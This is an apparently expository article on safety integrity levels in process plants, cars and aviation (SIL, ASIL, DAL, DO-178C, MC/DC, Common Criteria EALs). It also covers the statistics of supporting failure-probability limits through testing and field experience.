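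An analyst can deal with this by averaging the possible rates. Equal odds of once in ten years and once in 30 years give an average of once in 15 years, which requires a pfd of 7.5×10⁻⁴, or SIL 3. The result is closer to ten years than to 30 because the higher rate contributes more of the expected accidents. A cautious company might instead plan for the highest plausible rate. Either way, it should record the assumed rate beside the level, so that operators who see two demands in three years know to repeat the analysis.

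Assumptions about other protection have the same effect. If a relief valve would prevent the burst in nine out of ten missed shutdowns, the shutdown system can have a pfd ten times higher, 5×10⁻³, and SIL 2 is enough. But the analyst can multiply the figures like this only if whatever disables the shutdown system doesn't also disable the relief valve.

The level is also less precise than the calculation behind it. SIL 3 allows a pfd as high as 9×10⁻⁴, at which the reactor would burst at nearly twice the tolerable frequency. The engineers should therefore keep the required pfd of 5×10⁻⁴ in the specification.

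### From severity, exposure and controllability to an ASIL

A car passes through far more situations than a reactor, and its driver can often prevent an accident. ISO 26262 therefore replaces the division above with three rough ratings, which together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A for the lowest risks to D for the highest. A grade below A, called QM for "quality management", applies where a manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

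The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied the method to automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Its analysts took each hazard, listed the driving situations in which it could arise, and gave each situation three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
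- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates how well the driver or other people nearby could still avoid the harm.

The analysts assume that the electronics fail and work out how much that would matter, so they do not rate the probability of the failure itself.

Suppose lane centering stops without warning in a motorway bend. The car could leave its lane at high speed and hit a barrier or another vehicle, so the severity is S3. Motorway bends are part of everyday driving, so the exposure is E4. A driver who is paying attention can normally steer back, so an analyst might choose C2. In the ISO table that Volpe reproduces, S3, E4 and C2 give ASIL C. If the driver is reading a phone, the controllability becomes C3 and the result is ASIL D.

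In the table, the ASIL depends only on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Moving one rating by one class therefore never changes the ASIL by more than one level. Very different risks can also get the same ASIL. For a failure nobody can control, light injuries in everyday driving (S1, E4) and deaths in an unusual situation (S3, E2) both give ASIL B.

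Controllability gave the analysts the most trouble. At Level 2 automation, the car controls both speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and take over at once if needed. Experiments suggest that drivers often can't react that quickly. After less than an hour of automated driving in a simulator, drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. Another study suggested that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others estimated that drivers need around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 108 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in ten.

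The analysts therefore assessed Level 2 systems twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, treating inattention as foreseeable misuse. At Levels 4 and 5, the car may have no steering wheel or pedals. ISO 26262 gave them no clear guidance on controllability at those levels, so they chose C3 throughout.

The ASIL also depends on how the analyst divides driving into situations. Volpe's team used 48 situations for lane centering and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes, and gave each hazard the highest ASIL it reached in any of them, so that less dangerous situations could not average out a dangerous one. But an analyst who splits "motorway bend" into narrow cases, such as a wet bend at night beside a truck, makes each case look rare. If the exposure drops from E4 to E2 in every case, a hazard with S3 and C3 falls from ASIL D to ASIL B, although the car still drives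 on the same roads.

### How aviation assigns a DAL

In aviation, the level depends on the effect of a failure. The main American guidance for large airliners is the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. The resulting "failure conditions" describe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, taking the phase of flight and the weather into account.

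The severity of a failure condition determines both how often it may occur, as an average per flight hour, and how rigorously the developers must look for their own mistakes. Engineers grade this rigor as a development assurance level (DAL).

| Effect of the failure condition | Highest probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| None on safety | No limit | E |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
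| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

Rare demand lowers the required level less in aviation than it does for the chemical plant. A cargo hold's fire-suppression system goes unused on almost every flight, but if it has no backup, the FAA expects any single failure that disables it to meet at least the criteria for a major failure condition.

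The severity of a failure may depend on how the pilots respond. The FAA does not think anyone can yet put a probability on pilot error. If the crew would recognise a failure and could deal with it without excessive work, the manufacturer may assume that they will succeed. This is closer to a yes-or-no judgement than the four classes car analysts use for a driver's ability to cope. If a mistaken assumption leads the manufacturer to classify a catastrophic condition as major, the permitted probability rises 10,000-fold and the DAL falls from A to C. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

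### Where the 10⁻⁹ comes from and what it covers

The figure for catastrophic failures dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It decided that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard turned out to be impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

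10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The famous number comes from an approximate accident rate, a rough percentage and an assumed count.

The number of failure conditions matters because their risks add up. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single catastrophic failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times, which fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody anticipates in the whole life of the fleet. If the type had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, nine catastrophes would be expected.

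The 10⁻⁹ target, less than once in a billion hours, applies to the failure condition, though people sometimes read it as a limit for software such as a flight-control program. The condition may occur only when several components fail, perhaps in bad weather. Manufacturers calculate its probability by combining the failure rates of those components. The FAA treats a mistake in requirements, design or programming as an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Such errors have no failure rate to include in the calculation.

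Developers can find errors in simple systems by testing everything. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and developers may use development assurance instead. The DAL sets how rigorous that work must be. A supplier can therefore show that it developed its software to DAL A without any evidence that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The next section discusses whether the extra rigour makes such failures rare.

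Meeting the numerical target is not enough for hardware either. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so even a part that fails once in ten billion hours needs a backup if its loss would bring down the aircraft. The FAA allows an exception only where the failure is so implausible that any experienced person would rule it out, and it forbids using probabilities to make that case. It also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable. Because component data are imprecise, it may accept a result of up to 3×10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

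### What the levels have in common

| Scheme | What determines the level | What the level fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-3 | The level of risk, on scales that the authority defines | The degree of confidence that the integrity level claim is true |
| SIL (IEC 61508) | The risk reduction still needed, given the demand rate and other protection | A range of dangerous failure probabilities, and requirements against systematic faults |
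| ASIL (ISO 26262) | Severity, exposure and controllability | How strict the requirements for a safety goal are, including some hardware targets |
| DAL (civil aviation) | The severity of the failure condition | How rigorously developers look for errors; the probability target is separate |

All four schemes set stricter requirements for developers when more is at stake, and suppliers often publish tables that match one scheme's levels to another's. These tables often match ASIL D to SIL 3, and some match it to DAL B while others match it to DAL A. ISO 26262 contains no official conversion. One would be hard to write because rarer demands could move the same protective function from SIL 3 to SIL 2, while a DAL doesn't depend on demand rate. The top levels also cover accidents of different sizes, a carload of people for ASIL D and a full airliner for DAL A. A buyer who needs SIL 3 and receives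 a part with an ASIL D certificate still has to find out what the supplier showed about the part.

### How levels pass to the parts of a system

The required level applies to a whole function, and the developer then has to work out what each part must achieve. In the shutdown system, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller decides and a valve closes. The shutdown fails if any of the three fails, so their pfds roughly add up, and each part needs a lower pfd than the whole function. To meet a target of 5×10⁻⁴, the developer could allow 10⁻⁴ each for the sensor and the controller and 3×10⁻⁴ for the valve. Three parts that each just qualify for SIL 3, with pfds close to 10⁻³, would together have a pfd of nearly 3×10⁻³ and reach only SIL 2.

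For each hazard in a car, developers set a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as preventing unintended steering. If one goal covers several hazards, it takes the highest ASIL among them. Developers then derive requirements for the sensors, controllers and software from the goal, and these requirements inherit its ASIL.

Developing every part to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets developers split some requirements between redundant parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. For example, if two controllers can each prevent the unintended steering alone, the developer can build both to ASIL B, or one to C and the other to A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level in every permitted split. Engineers write the new level B as "B(D)" to show that it came from an ASIL D requirement.

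The split makes sense only if the two parts are unlikely to fail together. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that the developer has to assign the redundant requirements to "sufficiently independent" elements, and that if this is impossible, each requirement keeps the original ASIL. The developer would then have to build both controllers to ASIL D, so the second one would save no effort.

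The arithmetic shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the chemical plant installs two complete shutdown systems, each with a pfd of 1 in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000, which easily meets the limit of 5×10⁻⁴. Now suppose that one in 20 of each system's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The chance that both fail is then about

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059,

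which misses the limit. The shared causes account for 85% of the total. Adding a third system with the same weakness could not bring the figure below 5×10⁻⁴. The plant needs to remove the shared causes, for example by giving each system its own power supply.

Design errors are worse. If every controller runs the same program, the programming error described earlier keeps the pfd at 1 in 200 or higher, however many controllers the plant buys. Two teams could write different programs, but both programs would be wrong if the teams shared a specification with the wrong pressure limit.

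The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, two backup computers with an unexamined common weakness do not satisfy the rule. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes a lost power supply, a small fire, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance. For example, a mechanic can undo the redundancy by fitting the same part wrongly in both channels.

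Parts that aren't redundant can also interfere with each other. If a car's entertainment program shares a processor with the steering software, an error in the entertainment program could overwrite the steering software's memory. ISO covers this in the same Part 9, under criteria for the coexistence of elements. The developer has to show that the entertainment program can't disturb the steering, or develop it to the steering software's level.

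Some shared causes involve no fault. A camera and a laser scanner may have separate electronics, power supplies and software, yet thick fog can blind both while each works as designed. ISO limits Part 9 to hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. An analysis limited to malfunctions could therefore treat the two sensors as independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes ways to extend the analysis of dependent failures to technological shortcomings like these.

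A part's level can also become wrong when the part is put to a new use. Volpe's analysts assessed power steering on the assumption that an attentive driver would quickly correct a fault. If the electronics failed, the steering could fall back to manual control. When lane centering uses the same steering in a car that drives itself, there may be nobody ready to take the wheel. The steering may then have to keep working after a fault, which calls for a different design. A manufacturer who reuses the steering because of its old ASIL would still be assuming that a driver can take over.

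## What each level requires and whether it delivers confidence

A hardware engineer working on a SIL 3 shutdown system can look up how often valves fail and choose a more reliable one. Programmers have no failure rates for unwritten software, so the standards require them to complete certain tasks, with more required at higher levels. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether completing these tasks justifies the confidence people place in the level.

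### From a level to a list of tasks

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, contains tables of techniques with a grade for each SIL. Most grades are "recommended" (R) or "highly recommended" (HR). A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why and get the assessor to agree. Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, a white paper from a seller of testing tools, reproduces many grades from the 2010 edition, including these:

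| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Static analysis (examining the code without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal inspection | R | R | HR | HR |
| Stress testing | R | R | HR | HR |
| Static analysis of run-time errors | R | R | R | HR |
| Error guessing (testing for mistakes that experience suggests) | R | R | R | R |

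The grades don't specify how thoroughly the developer has to apply each technique, so a formal inspection could take an afternoon or a week. The 61508 Association (2023) addresses this by adding "levels of rigour" in a template for assessors. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the lowest level, R1, and SIL 3 requires R2. At SIL 3, for example, the developer has to show that the software requirements cover all the system requirements, perhaps by checking every state the system can be in. At SIL 4, the developer also has to specify the safety function in a mathematical notation and analyse it systematically. Much of the work is the same at every level, including version control, reviewed requirements and a record of every test result.

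Civil aviation relies on DO-178C, a standard for airborne software whose levels A to D match the DALs. It lists objectives, which are results the developer has to achieve, such as software requirements that comply with the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, that the activities it describes are only suggestions. But under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, a manufacturer that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

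| Level | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | – |
| C | 62 | Checks on the detailed requirements and the source code |
| B | 69 | More checks on verifiability and on compatibility with the aircraft's computer, and stricter test coverage |
| A | 71 | The strictest test coverage, and checks on machine code with no counterpart in the source code |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, DO-178C requires the developer to show that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements but sets no objective for checking the source code.

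Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more, so that nobody verifies their own work. Level B requires independence for 13 more objectives than Level C, including checks that the source code complies with the detailed requirements and that the algorithms are accurate.

IEC 61508 also sets how independent the people who assess the finished system must be. SIL 1 requires only an independent person, who could be a colleague from another project. SIL 4 requires an organisation with separate management. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the required independence depends on how new and complex the design is and how much experience the company has with similar ones.

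### Structural test coverage from level to level

Structural coverage is another name for code coverage, and both standards ask for more of it as the level rises.

| What the tests must do | IEC 61508: highly recommended from | DO-178C: required from |
|---|---|---|
| Enter every routine | SIL 1 | – |
| Run every statement | SIL 2 | Level C |
| Take every branch | SIL 3 | Level B |
| Show that each condition can change the decision by itself | SIL 4 | Level A |

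Engineers call the last of these modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). ISO 26262 highly recommends it for ASIL D.

Suppose the controller should close the valve if sensor A or sensor B reads above 20 bar, unless a maintenance lock is on. The programmer types "and" instead of "or", so the valve closes only if both sensors read high. If one sensor breaks and reads low, the valve stays open in every emergency.

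The testers first raise both sensor readings above 20 bar with the lock off. The valve closes, and this one test runs every statement. They then lower both readings and the valve stays open, which covers the other branch. The program has now passed with full branch coverage, but it still contains the error.

For MC/DC, the testers also have to show that sensor B can change the decision by itself. They keep sensor A high and the lock off, and lower only sensor B. The valve should still close, but it doesn't, so they find the error. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for MC/DC.

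The other programming error, which makes the controller miss fast rises in pressure, could go undetected even then. If it comes from a filter that smooths the sensor readings too much, tests with slow rises can run every statement and satisfy MC/DC without revealing it. The plant's operators also need to know which emergencies the tests have covered. The 61508 Association's template partly addresses this by calling for targets, from SIL 3, for covering the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the software will meet in use. Those targets help only if whoever writes the profile thinks to include fast rises.

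### What a software level means for failure probability

Almost everything in these lists concerns how people develop and check the software, because a programming error, unlike a worn spring, has no failure rate that engineers could look up. In the calculation for the shutdown system, the pfds for the sensor, controller and valve add up to the limit of 5×10⁻⁴. If the engineers take all three figures from hardware failure rates, they leave out the software and so in effect assume that it never fails. The error with fast rises would add 5×10⁻³ and bring the total to 5.5×10⁻³, eleven times the limit. The developer could have completed every SIL 3 task and still have that error in the program.

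The phrase "SIL 3 software" is misleading because the numerical range for SIL 3 applies to the whole safety function. IEC 61508 rates components, such as programs, on a separate scale called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. A program with SC 3 has met the requirements against systematic faults that allow its use in a SIL 3 function, provided the engineers follow its safety manual. Nobody has measured whether it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Level A software under DO-178C has likewise met a set of requirements without anyone measuring its failure rate.

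### From completed tasks to confidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE leave it to the authority that defines the levels to justify why each level's requirements give enough confidence. A calculation shows what a numerical justification would need. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 comparable programs initially contain an error serious enough to push the pfd over its limit. If the required tasks find 90% of these errors and the developers correct them, two of the 100 programs are still bad. A buyer who knows only that a program has been through the process can be 98% confident in it. That figure drops to 90% if the tasks find only half the errors, and rises to 99% if they find 95%. The paperwork would look much the same in all three cases, so the buyer needs to know how common serious errors are and what share of them the tasks find.

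Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the assurance case that DO-178C implies, using the standard's own wording and speculating as little as possible. For each conclusion, they looked for the reason the listed objectives were enough to support it. They seldom found one, either in DO-178C or in its companion document of explanations. At Level D, for example, the requirements have to be compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable, and the best justification they could give was a statement that this is enough for Level D.

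The committee left its reasons out, although its members had tried to write a full rationale. They mostly agreed that the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons for them, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this disagreement is one cause of the differences that manufacturers report between assessors.

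They found DO-178C's overall argument reasonable, provided that a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements and the right level. In their view, whether the detailed objectives are enough depends on the project. They also found that all the differences between Levels A and B concern confidence in the evidence, while the main argument for the software stays the same. This fits the current definition of an integrity level as a degree of confidence quite well, but it doesn't show how much confidence the extra work for Level A adds.

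### The case against relying on process

Critics of SILs have focused on this missing link. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so people apply it inconsistently and often wrongly. A common mistake is to call a system SIL 3 because its developers followed a SIL 3 process. Johnson, in the teaching slides *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls this kind of reasoning circular. Engineers follow a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but they can't find out whether the process works without knowing that rate.

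An article in the newsletter of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club finds no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate that a SIL implies. It argues that such a link could hold only on average, which is a serious limitation for anyone buying a single system. Suppose 99 of 100 programs never fail and the last one fails on one demand in 20. The average pfd is then 5×10⁻⁴, exactly the limit for the shutdown system, but the plant that gets the last program has a pfd 100 times higher.

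The same article objects that developers get no credit for building two different shutdown subsystems, because the software in both must still meet the requirements for the top-level SIL. A second, different program may make the plant safer, but writing it doesn't shorten the list of required tasks. ISO 26262 does give such credit, through ASIL decomposition.

*Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?* (2001), by the British safety researchers McDermid and Pumfrey, considers the disagreement between standards. They argued there was too little evidence that the prescribed techniques achieve what the levels imply. They wanted developers to start from the ways their particular software could contribute to a hazard and choose evidence that addresses them.

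The US National Research Council made a similar case in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Its committee considered a good process necessary but not sufficient, and wanted developers to state explicit claims about a system and support them with direct evidence from testing and analyzing it. For the shutdown controller, a record of four design reviews is evidence about the process. An analysis showing that the program responds to every rise of up to 10 bar per second is direct evidence, and attempting that analysis would have exposed the error with fast rises.

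The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate than this example suggests. Test results are evidence about the program, while the coverage figure describes how thoroughly it was tested. An assessor needs both. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction likewise contains one argument that the software is correct and another that the evidence for this deserves confidence. The critics' objection is strongest where a developer offers only the second argument.

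### What can be said for levels

One reply is that direct evidence depends on a disciplined process. Suppose the developer has 5,000 successful test shutdowns, but nobody recorded which version of the program was running. The tests may be evidence about a program that the plant doesn't use. Holloway and Graydon give similar reasons for DO-178C's rules on managing versions and changes, one of the few areas where they could explain what each objective was for. Without problem reports, for instance, a tester might find an error that nobody corrects. The National Research Council's committee also considered a rigorous process essential for preserving the chain of evidence.

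Levels also let people compare projects. ISO/IEC/IEEE consider agreements between suppliers and buyers an important use of integrity levels. A plant owner can ask three suppliers for SC 3 and receive roughly comparable work, whereas an expert would need weeks to compare three unique safety arguments. A fixed list of requirements also makes it harder for a supplier under pressure to drop an expensive test late in a project. Levels help less if assessors interpret the same list differently, as manufacturers say happens in aviation.

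Practitioners often find the service record the most convincing reply. Airliners have flown for decades with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and investigators have rarely traced a fatal crash to a programming mistake. This is good evidence that aviation's whole system of design, checking, training and maintenance works, but weaker evidence for the software levels, because nobody can separate their effect from the rest.

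The record also depends on correct requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings much as its designers had specified. Holloway and Graydon warn that a team following DO-178C can correctly implement bad requirements. Such accidents are therefore evidence against treating Level A as proof that a system is safe, though not against DO-178C's ability to catch programming errors.

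### Whether higher levels mean fewer failures

Accident records are a poor way to compare the levels. Level D software controls functions whose failure has only minor effects, so it would cause few crashes even if it were full of errors. Comparing errors or failures per hour would be more useful, but the projects would also have to be similar. Software at the top levels often has a larger budget and a more experienced team, and its designers may deliberately keep it simple. Any of these could reduce failures even if the extra tasks had no effect.

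Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence research company, described static analysis of aircraft software in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003). The software had already been developed under DO-178B, the previous edition. The analysts found no clear difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

This casts some doubt on the value of MC/DC, the main extra test requirement at Level A. But an anomaly in the code is not necessarily a dangerous failure, and A and B are the two levels with the most similar requirements. The result doesn't show that Level A software is no better than Level D software, which has 45 fewer objectives. It also doesn't support the factor of ten between neighbouring SILs. To defend that factor for software, someone would have to show that moving from the SIL 2 tasks to the SIL 3 tasks removes about 90% of the remaining probability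 of failure. It is hard to see how adding branch coverage, formal inspections and stress tests would produce that particular number.

The more defensible claim is that the extra tasks at higher levels find some more errors, and that developers should do more of these tasks when lives depend on the result. This supports ranking the levels, but it doesn't justify the failure probabilities people attach to them.

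### A scale that grades only the evaluation

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, avoids some of this confusion because its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) describe how deeply evaluators examined a product. At EAL1, evaluators test the product's functions against its documentation. By EAL4, they also examine its design and part of its source code, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

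A separate document, the security target, describes what the product is supposed to protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. A firewall with modest security claims might be evaluated at EAL5, and another with ambitious claims only at EAL2. The EAL5 certificate gives more confidence in a weaker claim, so a buyer who compares only the levels could choose the wrong firewall.

Windows 2000 showed how large the difference can be. It received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, for requirements that assumed well-managed organisations, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. Microsoft kept fixing serious security flaws in it for years. These flaws didn't contradict the certificate, because it didn't cover determined attackers on the internet.

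The separation is not complete, because at higher EALs the evaluators also search for weaknesses that more capable attackers could exploit. A high level therefore provides some evidence about the product's resistance, but no EAL corresponds to a probability that an attack will succeed. By contrast, each of the four SILs refers to both a range of failure probabilities and a list of software techniques, which makes it tempting to infer one from the other.

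### The revision of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 may make that inference less tempting. Comments on an earlier draft of the software part closed in May 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025*, 2025), and the final draft was registered on 1 June 2026 (DPS, Albania's standards body, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*). Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists voting as closed on 13 November 2026, the same date as for Part 1, and the edition as still in development. Developers therefore continue to work from the 2010 tables.

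The catalogue's list of changes includes a clearer distinction between the SIL a safety function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved. This addresses the habit of calling a program "SIL 3" and inferring a failure probability from the label. In Part 1, IEC is also adding requirements for the independence of people who carry out assurance activities, and more detailed requirements for their competence.

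The new Part 3 also adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for the tools developers use to write and check software. It incorporates the IEC's requirements for reusing existing software, first published separately in 2016, and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. None of the listed changes supplies failure data for the techniques in the tables.

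## How testing and past operation support a numerical limit

Nobody has failure data for the techniques in the IEC 61508 tables, so a developer has to observe the system itself to support a limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Supporting the shutdown system's limit of 5×10⁻⁴ takes several thousand tests, which is feasible, but aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take hundreds of thousands of years. Assessors can sometimes accept fewer tests if they already have good reasons to trust the system.

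### The rule for failure-free tests

Suppose the shutdown system's pfd is exactly at the limit, b = 5×10⁻⁴. It then passes a test with probability 1 − b, or 0.9995. If the tests are independent, it passes two in a row with probability (1 − b)² and n in a row with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore claim that the pfd is at most b with confidence

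1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

The 5,000 failure-free test shutdowns in the first example give 92% confidence. Reaching 95% takes 5,990 tests, and 99% takes 9,209. For small limits, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the limit for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by the limit for 99%, so a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many tests.

The 99% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system meets the limit. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that confidence in this classical sense limits the chance that a system passes every test despite missing the limit. If every system a company submitted just missed the limit, about one in 100 would still pass, and every one that passed would miss the limit. To work out how likely the claim is to be true, an assessor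 also needs some idea, before the tests, of how likely the system is to meet the limit.

### What the rule assumes

The developer has to draw the test demands at random, in the proportions that the plant will produce. If one emergency in 200 involves a fast rise in pressure, 9,209 tests will include about 46 of them, and a controller that misses fast rises will almost certainly fail. The tests may leave out a type of emergency that makes up only one in 20,000, but failing in every such case would add only 5×10⁻⁵ to the system's pfd, a tenth of the limit. A wrong estimate of the proportions is more serious. If the developer puts fast rises at one in 20,000 when the true share is one in 200, there is a 63% chance that the tests contain none, and a system that fails on every fast rise can then pass with a pfd ten times the limit.

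Each test also has to add new information. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs normally gives the same answer. If testers replay 100 recorded emergencies 92 times each, the replays count as only 100 tests, which support a pfd of only about 1 in 22 at 99% confidence. Independence is most plausible when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them.

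The system must stay the same throughout, so a software update or wear interrupts the count. The shutdown claim no longer holds once a valve has closed 1,000 times, so 9,209 tests would need at least ten valves. The developer could test the controller alone on a simulator, but the controller's share of the limit is only 10⁻⁴. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes 46,050 tests, or 32 days at one test a minute.

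Finally, the testers have to recognise every failure. If their equipment misses half the failures at random, a clean record supports a limit of 10⁻³ instead of 5×10⁻⁴. The problem is worse if the equipment's expected results come from the same specification as the controller. An error in the specification then affects both, and no number of tests will reveal it.

### What one failure does

Suppose the system fails one of the 9,209 tests. A system at the limit would fail at most once with probability

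(1 − b)ⁿ + nb(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 5.6%, so the confidence drops from 99% to 94.4%. A developer who plans from the start to allow one failure needs about 13,300 tests for 99%. The plan has to come first. If the developer aims for 9,209 clean tests, sees one failure and only then extends the series to 13,300, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 1% to 1.6%.

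Even systems that easily meet the limit often fail at least one test. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, five times better than required, has a 60% chance of failing at least once in 9,209 tests. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, a system needs a pfd of about 1.1×10⁻⁵.

After a failure has been corrected, the more conservative choice is to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume that the correction changed nothing. Most developers will want to start counting again, which Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 is less cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2025) take up that work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In one example, a program that needs 4,602 tests without a failure needs 9,229 in total after one failure. If the failure came during the first 4,602 tests, at least 4,627 remain, slightly more than the 4,602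 that a fresh start would require. Even the conservative approach assumes that the correction did no harm, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program.

### When a product is "proven in use"

The supplier of an existing product can count real demands instead of tests. Part 7 of IEC 61508 includes field experience and probabilistic testing among its techniques. For a pfd below 10⁻ˣ, Annex D of that part calls for 3×10ˣ failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6×10ˣ at 99%. These are rounded figures from the same rule. For a pfd of 10⁻³, the upper end of SIL 3, they give 3,000 and 4,600 demands, and the shutdown system's stricter limit needs twice as many.

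For functions that work continuously, the same figures apply to hours of operation. Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 99% confidence takes 4.6×10⁷ failure-free hours. One controller would need 5,250 years to accumulate those hours, but 1,000 identical controllers would need just over five years.

The operating record of a system that acts only in emergencies should be counted in demands rather than hours. Suppose a supplier's shutdown systems have together spent 20 million hours in service, and each plant has an emergency once in ten years. The systems have then faced only about 230 emergencies. Even if every one ended safely, that gives 11% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 5×10⁻⁴. A thousand such plants would take 92 years to reach 9,200 demands.

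Service records are also less likely than planned tests to satisfy the assumptions. The supplier may not know which version each customer ran, and customers may restart a frozen controller without reporting it. If the supplier hears about only one failure in four, a record with no failures supports a limit four times as high as it would if every failure were reported.

A good record in one plant may also not carry over to another, as with the slow and fast pressure rises. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and they note that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly between sites. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A different pattern of use could make one of those faults appear every week.

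### Why testing cannot show 10⁻⁹ per hour

If a system's failure rate is constant, t hours without a failure give a confidence of 1 − e^(−λt) that the rate is no higher than λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 99% confidence requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years. The fleet in the aviation example, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. If none of those aircraft ever suffered the failure in question, confidence in the 10⁻⁹ rate would be only 8.6% by the time the airlines had retired them.

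Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assessor's prior belief and updates it with the test results. They consider an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this assessor, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about one chance in a million of running a billion. An assessor with a strong prior belief can be more optimistic, but that optimism comes almost entirely from the belief. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor has to believe nearly that much before testing starts.

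Such a belief could come from the developer's record. But even if ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, an assessor with no prior opinion should give the next one only an 11/12 (92%) probability of meeting its own. Littlewood and Strigini also consider mathematical proofs, simple design and gradual improvement of older products. Each source helps, but they expect even a combination of them to fall far short. They accept that a program could be this reliable, but conclude that nobody would know it until the program had run for a very long time.

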